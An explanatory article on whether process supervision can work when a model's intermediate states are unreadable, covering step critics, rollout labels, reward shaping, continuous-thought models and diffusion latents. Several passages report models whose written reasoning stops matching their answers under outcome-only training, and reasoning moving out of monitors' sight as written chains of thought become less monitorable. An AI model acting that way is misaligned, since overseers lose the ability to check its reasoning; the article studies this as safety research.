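# Can process supervision work when intermediate states are not human-interpretable?

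## What is process supervision, and which steps can nobody read?

Process supervision trains or checks an AI system by giving feedback on the intermediate steps of its computation. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final output. Researchers developed process supervision for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly on mathematics problems, where a person can read and judge each line of working. Other systems do their intermediate work in a form that people cannot read. An image generator produces dozens of arrays of noisy numbers along the way, and some experimental language models feed vectors back into themselves instead of writing sentences. It is not obvious what feedback on a step means when nobody can read the step and judge whether it is right.

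Outcome supervision and process supervision can grade the same solution differently. In one school math problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the solver must find how many masks he uses in two days. A language model multiplied three by two to get six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get 12. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because 12 is correct, but process supervision accepts the first step and rejects the second. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) picked this as a particularly bad example. The model had been trained only on final answers, so nothing in its training required the steps to make sense.

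### The founding experiments

Uesato's group at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. For the outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples, then over several rounds had it generate solutions and trained it on those that ended in the right number. Human raters then checked solutions with correct answers for wrong steps.

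The group also trained critics to choose among 96 sampled solutions. Where there was no critic, the most common answer won.

| Training of the model | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained critic | 14.8% | 4.4% |
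| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained critic | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained critic | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two training methods produced nearly the same accuracy on final answers, though outcome-based training needed only a few tokens of human input per question and process-based training needed hundreds. The quality of the reasoning differed much more between them. The reasoning figures are noisy, however. The 19.8% error rate falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

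The two critics learned from different labels. After each step, the outcome-trained critic had to predict whether the solution would end in the right answer. This is an estimate of value, the expected final reward if generation continues from a given intermediate state. The step-trained critic had to predict whether a person would accept the steps so far. This is closer to validity, meaning that a step is justified by what came before it, whatever the final answer. The outcome-trained critic's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and his co-authors suspected that the critic found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer internally. They warned against generalising from this result, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, whereas in other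 domains bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result. The result may also not carry over to unreadable steps, because the critic was itself a language model and could already process the language the steps were written in.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They used the MATH dataset of competition-style problems and a generator built from GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step of the generator's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers trained a step critic on these labels. A step critic is a learned model that scores an intermediate state, and it is usually called a process reward model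 when the steps are written reasoning. The critic estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of those probabilities was the score for the whole solution. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give about 0.38, so a single doubtful step gives an otherwise sound solution a low score.

They tested the critic by best-of-N selection. A fixed generator writes N solutions to a problem, the critic picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks its final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step critic picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. A critic trained on outcome labels did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step critic's lead over both grew with N. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, with 100 solutions per question, the step critic reached 72.9%, the outcome critic 63.8%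 and the majority vote 61.3%.

Differences in training data confounded this large comparison. The outcome critic had about ten times as many solutions, while the step critic's data leaned heavily towards wrong solutions that looked convincing. To control for this, Lightman and his co-authors ran a smaller experiment in which the large step critic replaced the human labellers. They trained small critics on identical sets of solutions, changing only the kind of label, and those trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. They thought that scale could also explain why Uesato's group had seen similar answer accuracy from both methods, since in their own results a little process supervision was worth about as much as a lot of outcome supervision. The study was limited to supervising the critic, and the team never trained the generator against it.

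### What readable steps were good for

Written steps served three purposes at once in this work, and nobody had much reason to pull them apart.

Step labels make the training signal denser. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. An outcome label marks only the final answer as wrong, so the learner has to work out where the trouble began. Step labels mark the first six steps as correct and the seventh as incorrect. Lightman and his colleagues believed that this easier credit assignment explained their result. On hard problems, nearly every sampled solution contains a mistake somewhere, so the learner gains very little from being told that another one is wrong.

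They also gave a critic a basis for choosing among samples, which can improve answers without changing the model that produces them. A system can use the same scores to decide when not to answer. When Uesato's group let their model decline the 30% of questions on which its critic was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Finally, readable steps let people check how the model had reached its answer. OpenAI presented this as an alignment benefit in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), its public announcement of the Lightman results. It argued that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse and makes interpretable reasoning more likely, while outcome supervision may reward a bad process and is harder to scrutinise. Because process supervision also improved accuracy, OpenAI described it as having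 a negative "alignment tax", at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

The experiments support some of these purposes better than others. Lightman's team graded every chosen solution by its final answer, so their results are evidence about training signals and selection. They argued that process supervision helps with checking but did not measure this. Uesato's group did measure reasoning errors. They also noted, and it is still true, that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network, where most of the computation takes place.

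When a step is a vector that nobody can read, a score for it can still improve training or help pick the better of two samples, as long as the score predicts the final reward. People can use such a score without learning what the vector represents or whether the model had good grounds for computing it. Automatic labels had already reduced the reliance on human judgement. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists earlier methods that derive step labels from tree search or from rollouts (completions generated from a chosen step), and it takes its own labels from the proof checker Lean. In all of these methods, however, the steps were still text that a person could inspect.

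### Three kinds of unreadable state

Uesato and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that people can directly supervise reasoning steps in natural language, in contrast to repeated computation "in activation space", that is, in the numbers inside a network. People cannot directly supervise three kinds of state, each for a different reason.

A noisy latent is the partly denoised array of numbers that a diffusion or flow model holds between its first and last steps. Most image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. In training, the developer takes the compressed version of a real picture, z₀, and mixes it with random noise ε:

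z_t = a_t · z₀ + b_t · ε

As t rises, a_t shrinks towards zero and b_t grows, until almost nothing of the picture is left. The network learns to estimate the noise from z_t. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and reverses this process. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the sampler removes part of it, often over 20 to 50 steps. (A flow model estimates a direction of travel from noise to picture, but the loop is much the same.) Each intermediate state is a few thousand numbers or more, with no grammar or claims, and it is hard to say what would make one "correct". The state is still partly readable, because rearranging the equation gives a guess at the finished latent, (z_t − b_t · ε̂)/a_t, where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. That guess decodes to a blur early in the process and to something that looks almost like the final image near the end.

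A continuous thought is a hidden-state vector that a language model feeds back to itself in place of a written reasoning token. An ordinary model turns its last-layer vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, skips the conversion to a token during reasoning and uses the vector itself as the next input. The model returns to words for the answer. The researchers trained it by replacing written reasoning steps with these vectors a few at a time. A vector can carry more information than a written token, because a token is one choice out of perhaps 50,000, whereas the hidden vector of even the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers and can represent several possible next steps at once. But the steps replaced by vectors contain no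 words for a person to grade.

Huginn-3.5B, a research model from 2025, keeps refining the vectors at the positions it already has, whereas Coconut carries its vector forward to the next position in the sequence. Huginn turns the input into vectors, applies one block of layers to them repeatedly, usually 32 times, and only then produces the next token. If e is the encoded input and s the state, each pass computes s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) with the same weights R. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains the general design with a smaller openly available model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its vectors through the same 22 blocks twice. It does as much computation as a 44-block model but stores the weights of only 22. Both Coconut and Huginn process a vector again at a point where a conventional reasoning model could have written text.

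A compressed plan is a few vectors or discrete codes that stand for a longer stretch of reasoning or planning. An encoder network produces it from the long version, such as a paragraph of working or a series of robot movements. Many designs keep a learned codebook, which is a numbered list of vectors, and replace each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry. The plan might then be the sequence 417, 32, 8. A second network learns to produce the full text or the actions from those codes. Code 417 means only what the second network does with it, and that can change with the codes around it. Compression also merges the steps that a grader would label. If one code covers five steps of algebra and the fourth is wrong, the grader can't label that step separately.

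### How much current models leave unwritten

Readability is a matter of degree, and models that write out their reasoning also do more and more of it without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) examines what makes written reasoning more or less useful for monitoring. One of its two measures is how well a model can reason without writing any steps. That ability improved as base models became better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also improved it. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

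The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees the same trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that, in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

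An ordinary model can reason without writing it down, using the fixed stack of layers it runs for every token, so unwritten reasoning doesn't prove that a model uses continuous thoughts. No developer appears to have announced a deployed frontier model that reasons in continuous thoughts. Astra comes closest to a known case, but accounts of it conflict. Just before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed part of the model's performance to a technique that would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) described the technique as looping part of the network, as Huginn does. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) noted that OpenAI disputed the reporting. The company said that Astra writes out its reasoning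 less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more detail on the architecture later. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, took this as an argument that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, and noted that Pachocki had not denied the use of recurrence. Raschka thought looping was highly likely but unconfirmed, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's figure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but better aligned.

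If the factor of two is right, Astra is far from a model that does hundreds of reasoning steps in vectors. The evidence on supervising continuous thoughts therefore comes from research models, mostly small ones. Image generators, by contrast, have normally had unreadable intermediate states from the start.

### Measuring critics and training on outcomes

One measure common to experiments on all of these systems is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. It is the ceiling for best-of-N selection, in which a critic picks one of the N samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 83% when p = 0.2 and N = 8. Picking one of the eight at random succeeds 20% of the time and a perfect critic would reach that 83%, so a real critic can be placed between the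 two. Pass@N measures only whether answers are correct, so it counts lucky guesses as successes and gives no information about how the model reached its answers.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. If a critic gives two correct solutions 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Researchers also use ROC-AUC to evaluate probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect a stated property.

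A high figure can mislead in two ways. When bad cases are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If one case in a thousand is bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one. And if researchers pool scores from many problems, a critic can do well just by recognising which problems are easy. A critic that does only this gives every solution to the same problem the same score, so it is useless for best-of-N selection.

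For training, the method that recurs most often is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model generates a group of samples for the same prompt, and each sample i receives a reward r_i, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each sample with its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

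If four samples have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the choices in samples with a positive advantage more probable and those in samples with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. If all four samples are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

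Basic GRPO is pure outcome supervision because it assigns every step the advantage of the whole sample. If the face-mask solution had been one of the two correct samples, its claim that there are two days in a day would have received +1, like every other step.

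## What does a step label mean when no one can judge the step?

Critics and probes learn from labelled examples. People labelled PRM800K by reading each step, but an unreadable state needs another source of labels. Suppose that, partway through a longer problem, a language model replaces the written line "6 × 7 = 42" with a continuous thought. Researchers could label that vector in four ways.

- They can run rollouts from the vector and count how often the final answer is right. This estimates the vector's value but gives no information about its contents. It also needs some randomness after that point, because a model that always continues in the same way always reaches the same answer.
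- They can start from a written solution that contains the line and score how well the vector encodes it, for instance by comparing the vector with the model's hidden state after reading the line. A close match shows agreement with that one solution. A vector that encodes a different correct route scores badly, and a vector that matches may still have no effect on the answer.
- They can translate the vector with a text decoder, a model that turns a hidden state into words, and grade the words. The grade then applies to the translation. A decoder might write "6 × 7 = 42" because the problem calls for it, whatever the vector contains.
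- They can construct examples with a known property, such as problems with the answer slipped into the prompt and matching problems without it, and train a probe to tell the resulting vectors apart. The probe can detect that property in similar cases, unless it has learned some other difference between the two sets. It offers no protection against errors that nobody thought to construct.

Rollouts have the fewest requirements, only a final reward and a way to restart from the state. The same method therefore applies to a sentence, a noisy latent or one of Coconut's continuous thoughts.

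### Labels from rollouts

The best-known recipe comes from written mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model called the completer continues the solution N times from the chosen step. If c of those completions end in the right answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

soft label = c / N

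hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The soft label estimates value. The hard label only records whether the completer ever succeeded.

If the completer succeeds 30% of the time from a given state, the chance that ten rollouts include at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The hard label, which is positive if any rollout succeeds, is therefore nearly always positive, and it rarely distinguishes this state from one with a 90% success rate. The soft label, which is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, keeps the difference but is noisy. Its standard error here is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.14, so an estimate of 0.2 or 0.4 would be common. Separating a value of 0.3 from one of 0.4 by two standard errors takes about 180 rollouts from each state. Even with only eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions.

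To test the labels, Wang, Li and colleagues graded 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts agreed with the human grades 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more rollouts, because the completer had more chances to reach the right answer from a bad step. Soft labels moved closer to the human grades with more rollouts, though critics trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

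The critics improved the accuracy of final answers. Given 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the step critic selected a correct one for 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome critic and 45.4% for a majority vote. Training Mistral-7B with rewards from the step critic raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using an outcome critic.

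A rollout label also depends on the completer, the model that continues from the step. The label may be misleading if a weak completer fails from a good step or a strong one corrects an error in a bad step. Researchers can give written steps to a stronger completer, but usually only the model that produced a continuous thought can continue from it, so that model's weaknesses affect the label.

### Value and validity

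With enough rollouts, a soft label accurately estimates a step's value. A person who grades a written step judges its validity, and ranking steps by value can give the opposite order from ranking them by validity.

Suppose five points lie on a circle, straight lines join every pair, and a model must find the largest number of regions the lines can make inside the circle. It might check small cases, find 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions for one to four points, and assume that the number doubles each time. Or it might start to derive a formula by counting the lines and their crossings. Both routes lead to the correct answer, 16. Suppose the model finishes correctly 90% of the time from the doubling rule, which leaves only one easy multiplication, and 70% of the time from the derivation, which leaves more room for slips. A critic trained on value would score the doubling rule higher, 0.9 to 0.7, even though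 the rule is false, since six points give 31 regions and not 32.

More rollouts only make the ranking more certain. With 10,000 from each state, both standard errors fall below 0.005 and the guess still ranks higher. As long as the reward depends only on the final answer, each rollout from a state s earns 1 with probability V(s), the state's value, and 0 otherwise. Even unlimited rollouts reveal only V(s), so a valid state and an invalid state with the same value produce the same distribution of rewards. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that, under outcome supervision, any test of a step's correctness must rely on a difference between outcome distributions. Adding the six-point problem to the training set would discourage the doubling rule, but only because the rule gives a wrong answer there. The five-point state would keep its value of 0.9.

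*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term "process reward model" covers critics of both sorts. The choice of label affects what they can do. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba trained critics on three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They tested each critic by best-of-8 selection on seven problem sets, and separately on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step in a written solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

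| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgements (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The critics that were better at finding errors were slightly worse at choosing answers, and none beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The human labels came from a different set of solutions, so the cleanest comparison is between the labels from rollouts and those from the language-model judge, which cover the same solutions. The gap was much wider for solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. ProcessBench's hardest set, Omni-MATH, has 259 of these. A critic trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K caught it in 28.2%.

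Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was. A critic of the same size, trained on such data, caught 56.0% of the Omni-MATH cases. This filter can't be used on unreadable states, because the judge has to read the step. Newer work has not removed the need for such judgements. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the best critic on ProcessBench still led because of large-scale step supervision, while a critic trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low.

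How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning reaches a right answer. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand and found a substantial share of such cases, which rose with problem difficulty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, found very few on MATH-500 but many more when models had to pick the better of two responses and explain why. The rate of correct choices with flawed explanations was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A two-way choice is easy to get right by luck, so value is a poor guide to validity in that setting.

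Some researchers still try to locate errors using outcomes alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a critic to find the first logical error, using an idea from multiple-instance learning, in which a group counts as positive if at least one member is positive. A wrong answer then implies an error somewhere in the solution. The circle problem is difficult for this method because a right answer would mark the whole solution as free of errors.

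### When outcome data are enough

Step labels can also teach a model which steps earn reward, and final outcomes may be enough for that. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered a process of H steps in which taking action a_h in state s_h earns a reward r(s_h, a_h). Process data record every one of these rewards. Outcome data record only their sum, R. The proposed method looks for the reward function r̂ whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals:

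r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

It then uses r̂ in place of process labels. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let Ĵ(π) be the same quantity computed with r̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded runs and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy did. The error shrinks with more data and grows only polynomially with the number of steps, so outcome data are not fundamentally worse than process data for this purpose.

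Surprisingly, C concerns single steps, not whole sequences. Suppose the data came from random choices between two actions at each of ten steps, and π always takes the same action. The ratio is 2 for each step but 1,024 for the full sequence. Coverage of single steps is enough because different paths pass through the same states. If r̂ overrates the first half of a path by 0.3 and underrates the second half by 0.3, the total is still right. But other paths pass through the same middle state and continue differently, and their totals come out wrong. An offset shared by every path through that state goes undetected, but it is harmless because it never changes a total.

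The result requires data collected in advance, adequate coverage and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It is also much weaker when paths do not cross. In written reasoning the state is the entire text so far, so two different texts never merge, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole sequences. Coconut has the same problem because it adds each continuous thought to a growing sequence. A standard diffusion sampler is closer to the theorem's setting, since the next latent depends on the current one and not on how the sampler reached it.

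The crucial assumption for checking is that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. A grader might deduct marks for the doubling rule, but if the final reward is 1 for "16" whatever the method, that deduction is not part of R, and a model cannot learn it from any amount of outcome data.

The equivalence can also fail when a model learns by exploring. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from outcomes under certain coverage conditions. But it also presents a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, the dimension of the reward function. With a reward for each step, roughly d² samples are enough for a fixed accuracy.

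### Rewarding changes in value

A developer with value estimates could reward the model with the value of every state it reaches, but this can favor a worse route. Suppose one route passes through two states valued at 0.8 each and ends with an expected reward of 0.8, while another passes through two states valued at 0.5 each and ends with 1. The first route totals 2.4 and the second 2.0, although the second has the better result. Jia and colleagues proved that this kind of reward can select a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward.

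Paying for changes in value avoids the problem:

step reward = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the circle problem has a value of 0.6 at the start, the doubling rule earns +0.3 and the first step of the derivation earns +0.1. Summing the step rewards over a full solution cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final reward minus the starting value. Every attempt at a problem has the same starting value, so the summed rewards rank complete solutions in the same order as the final reward alone.

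This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. They proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change which policies are optimal. Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the added terms change every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. Shaping therefore creates no new incentive to take shortcuts, but it can't remove one that the final reward already contains. Its purpose is to give the learner earlier feedback about which steps helped.

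These scores are outcome-derived credit, computed from the rewards of final outputs without anyone judging the step itself. Like rollout labels, they depend on which policy finishes the solution. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends measuring changes in value with a separate "prover" policy rather than the model being trained. The 1999 theorem's guarantee holds only loosely in practice. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, applies differences in estimated value within GRPO, whose group normalisation departs from the theorem's conditions. The paper uses the theorem to support the form of the reward and does not claim its guarantee for the whole system.

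In formal proof, value and validity can agree. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal value function that rises along error-free steps and collapses at the first error. The shaped reward is then positive for error-free steps, negative for the first error and zero afterwards. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the final reward already depends on validity.

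### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to obtain step scores without rollouts. They started with two copies of a language model, a trainable one, π_θ, and a reference copy, π_ref. They defined the reward for a complete solution y as

r(y) = β · log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

where β is a scaling constant. They then trained π_θ so that this reward was high for solutions with right answers and low for those with wrong ones. A language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of its log-probabilities for the parts, so the reward splits into a score for each step:

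r_t = β · log(π_θ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t))

Here y_t is step t and y_<t is everything before it. The experiments used β = 0.05. At that value, a step scores 0.05 × ln 4, or about +0.07, if the trained model gives it four times the probability that the reference model does. It scores about −0.03 if the trained model gives it half the reference model's probability.

The scores up to step t add up to a kind of average of the final reward over the reference model's possible continuations. A large β brings the average close to the ordinary mean, which soft labels estimate, and a small β brings it close to the maximum, which hard labels approximate. The reward itself is learned, so errors in it carry over to the step scores.

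The best version chose correct MATH solutions 50.4% of the time across three generators and several sample sizes, compared with 47.8% for a Math-Shepherd critic trained on the same data. A simpler version reached 48.4% with about one thirty-ninth of the computation. Adding step labels from rollouts did not help. Yuan's team cautioned that this does not show step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy.

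This method still derives credit from outcomes, and it is not obviously better at finding invalid steps. Zhang and colleagues tested EurusPRM-Stage2, a critic built this way. It caught 20.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. However, it accepted only 19.1% of the fully sound solutions in that set, so many of its warnings were false alarms.

The method also needs each step's probability under both models. A model that samples discrete codes for a compressed plan assigns each code a probability, and a diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise at every step defines a probability density for the next latent. Coconut computes each continuous thought deterministically, so there is no probability ratio to calculate.

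### Steps that make checkable claims

When the final answer does not depend on whether the reasoning is valid, a developer has to reward validity separately. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* with a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first trained language models on 10,000 synthetic chess analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis listed candidate moves and stated, for example, what a move captured, how play might continue and what the winning chances were. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted these claims and checked them against the rules of chess and the output of the Stockfish chess engine. The model received a reward for accurate claims as well as for a good move.

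After initial training, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 found the best move in 21.5% of positions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the move raised this to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which the model chose the move rated highest in its own analysis fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. When the training also rewarded claims, the model found the best move in 54.5% of positions and followed its own analysis in 98.5%.

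A smaller experiment on GSM8K had a similar result. Outcome-only training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, while the share of final answers that matched the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The arithmetic within the steps improved slightly, from 63.8% correct to 65.8%. With verifiable process supervision, accuracy was 76.3%, 88.9% of final answers matched the reasoning, and 90.5% of the arithmetic was correct.

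These experiments show that a reward can make stated reasoning more accurate without making final answers worse. They do not establish that the model used its stated reasoning to choose the move. The method also depends on explicit claims that a program can locate, which continuous thoughts lack. A text decoder or a probe could try to supply the missing claims, but if a claim were false, the developer would not know whether the model had reasoned badly or the decoder or probe had misread the thought.

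## Can a critic score a half-finished image?

Noisy latents also contain no claims to check, and nobody can read them, but their value is well defined. This makes image generation the most favourable case for process supervision without readable steps.

For a flow model, the mixture of a finished latent x_0 and random noise x_1 is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

At t = 0.8, the result is one part picture to four parts noise. Many finished latents could have produced the same x_t, each with different noise, and some of them are more probable than others. The noisy latent therefore defines a probability distribution over finished images, and its value is the average reward over that distribution:

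V(x_t) = E[r(x_0) | x_t]

The reward r usually comes from a scorer, a network trained on people's choices between two pictures for the same prompt. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can turn one latent into many different images. A deterministic sampler always turns a given latent into the same image, so the average reward is simply that image's reward.

Labels also take much less computation to produce than in written mathematics, where Math-Shepherd had to complete each partial solution several times. Researchers can take a finished image, score it once, add any amount of noise and train a critic to predict the score from the noisy version. Go, Chung and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* that a sufficiently flexible critic trained this way with squared error learns the expected reward. If half the images that could have produced a noisy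 latent score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3, the latent's value is 0.6, the prediction with the smallest average squared error. This average covers the training images, though, and a generator may produce different ones.

### Scoring the average image

Many methods avoid training a critic for noisy latents. They give an ordinary scorer the guess at the finished image that can be computed from any noisy latent. In a flow model, x_t moves in the direction x_1 − x_0 as t rises, so moving back along that direction recovers the finished latent:

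x_t − t · (x_1 − x_0) = x_0

The network sees only x_t and cannot know which picture and which noise produced it. Its training rewards it for predicting a velocity v equal to the average of x_1 − x_0 over all the possibilities. With that velocity, the same step gives

x_t − t · v = E[x_0 | x_t]

This is the average of all the finished latents that x_t could have come from, and its score can differ greatly from their average score. Suppose x_0 is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the reward is its square. When x_t is pure noise, the average of the two possibilities is 0, which has a reward of 0. But both possible outcomes have a reward of 1, so the true value is 1.

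The error disappears as the noise is removed. In this example the average is tanh((1 − t) · x_t / t²), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. At t = 0.8 and x_t = 0.2, the average is about 0.06 and scores 0.004, although the true value is 1. At t = 0.2 and x_t = 0.8, the average and its score are both almost exactly 1, and the true value is still 1.

Similarly, if a dog might end up on the left or right of an image, the average of the possible images contains two faint dogs. A scorer may give this blend a low score even if it would give either finished image a high one. Its training also included few or no such blurred images. Each evaluation requires one pass through the generator and another through the decoder.

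Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO), a 2024 method, used a critic adapted from a scorer called PickScore to judge the decoded guess at each step. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* that this critic was inaccurate at high noise. SPO therefore trained only on timesteps 0 to 750 of 1,000, leaving out the noisiest quarter of the process.

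### Critics that read the latent directly

Zhang, Da and colleagues score noisy latents directly, without first guessing the finished image. Their latent reward model (LRM) starts as a copy of an image generator, which can already process latents at every noise level. It pools the generator's internal features into one vector and the prompt's features into another, then uses the similarity of the two vectors as the score. They trained it on pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human preferences, after adding the same amount of noise to both images.

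This training assumes that the better picture stays better under noise, which isn't always true. One picture may win on fine detail although the other matches the prompt more closely, and heavy noise removes the detail first. In more than 70% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs, automatic scorers rated the winner below the loser on aesthetics, prompt match or both. Of the 511,840 pairs with a winner, the researchers kept the 168,539 in which the winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser and was at most slightly worse in aesthetics.

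The generator was then trained using LRM's scores. It produced four candidates for the next latent from the current one. If LRM scored the best candidate far enough above the worst, training made the best more probable and the worst less probable. This raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 42.6% to 48.4% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers and colours. A version trained with SPO scored 40.5%.

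Most of that gain came from the steps that SPO had skipped. Training only on timesteps 750 to 950 gave 48.3%, whereas training only on timesteps 0 to 200 gave 40.1%, worse than no training at all. The researchers' explanation is that the generator determines layout and style early, while the latent is still mostly noise, and adds texture later. A critic that works only on nearly finished images therefore scores them after the most important features are set.

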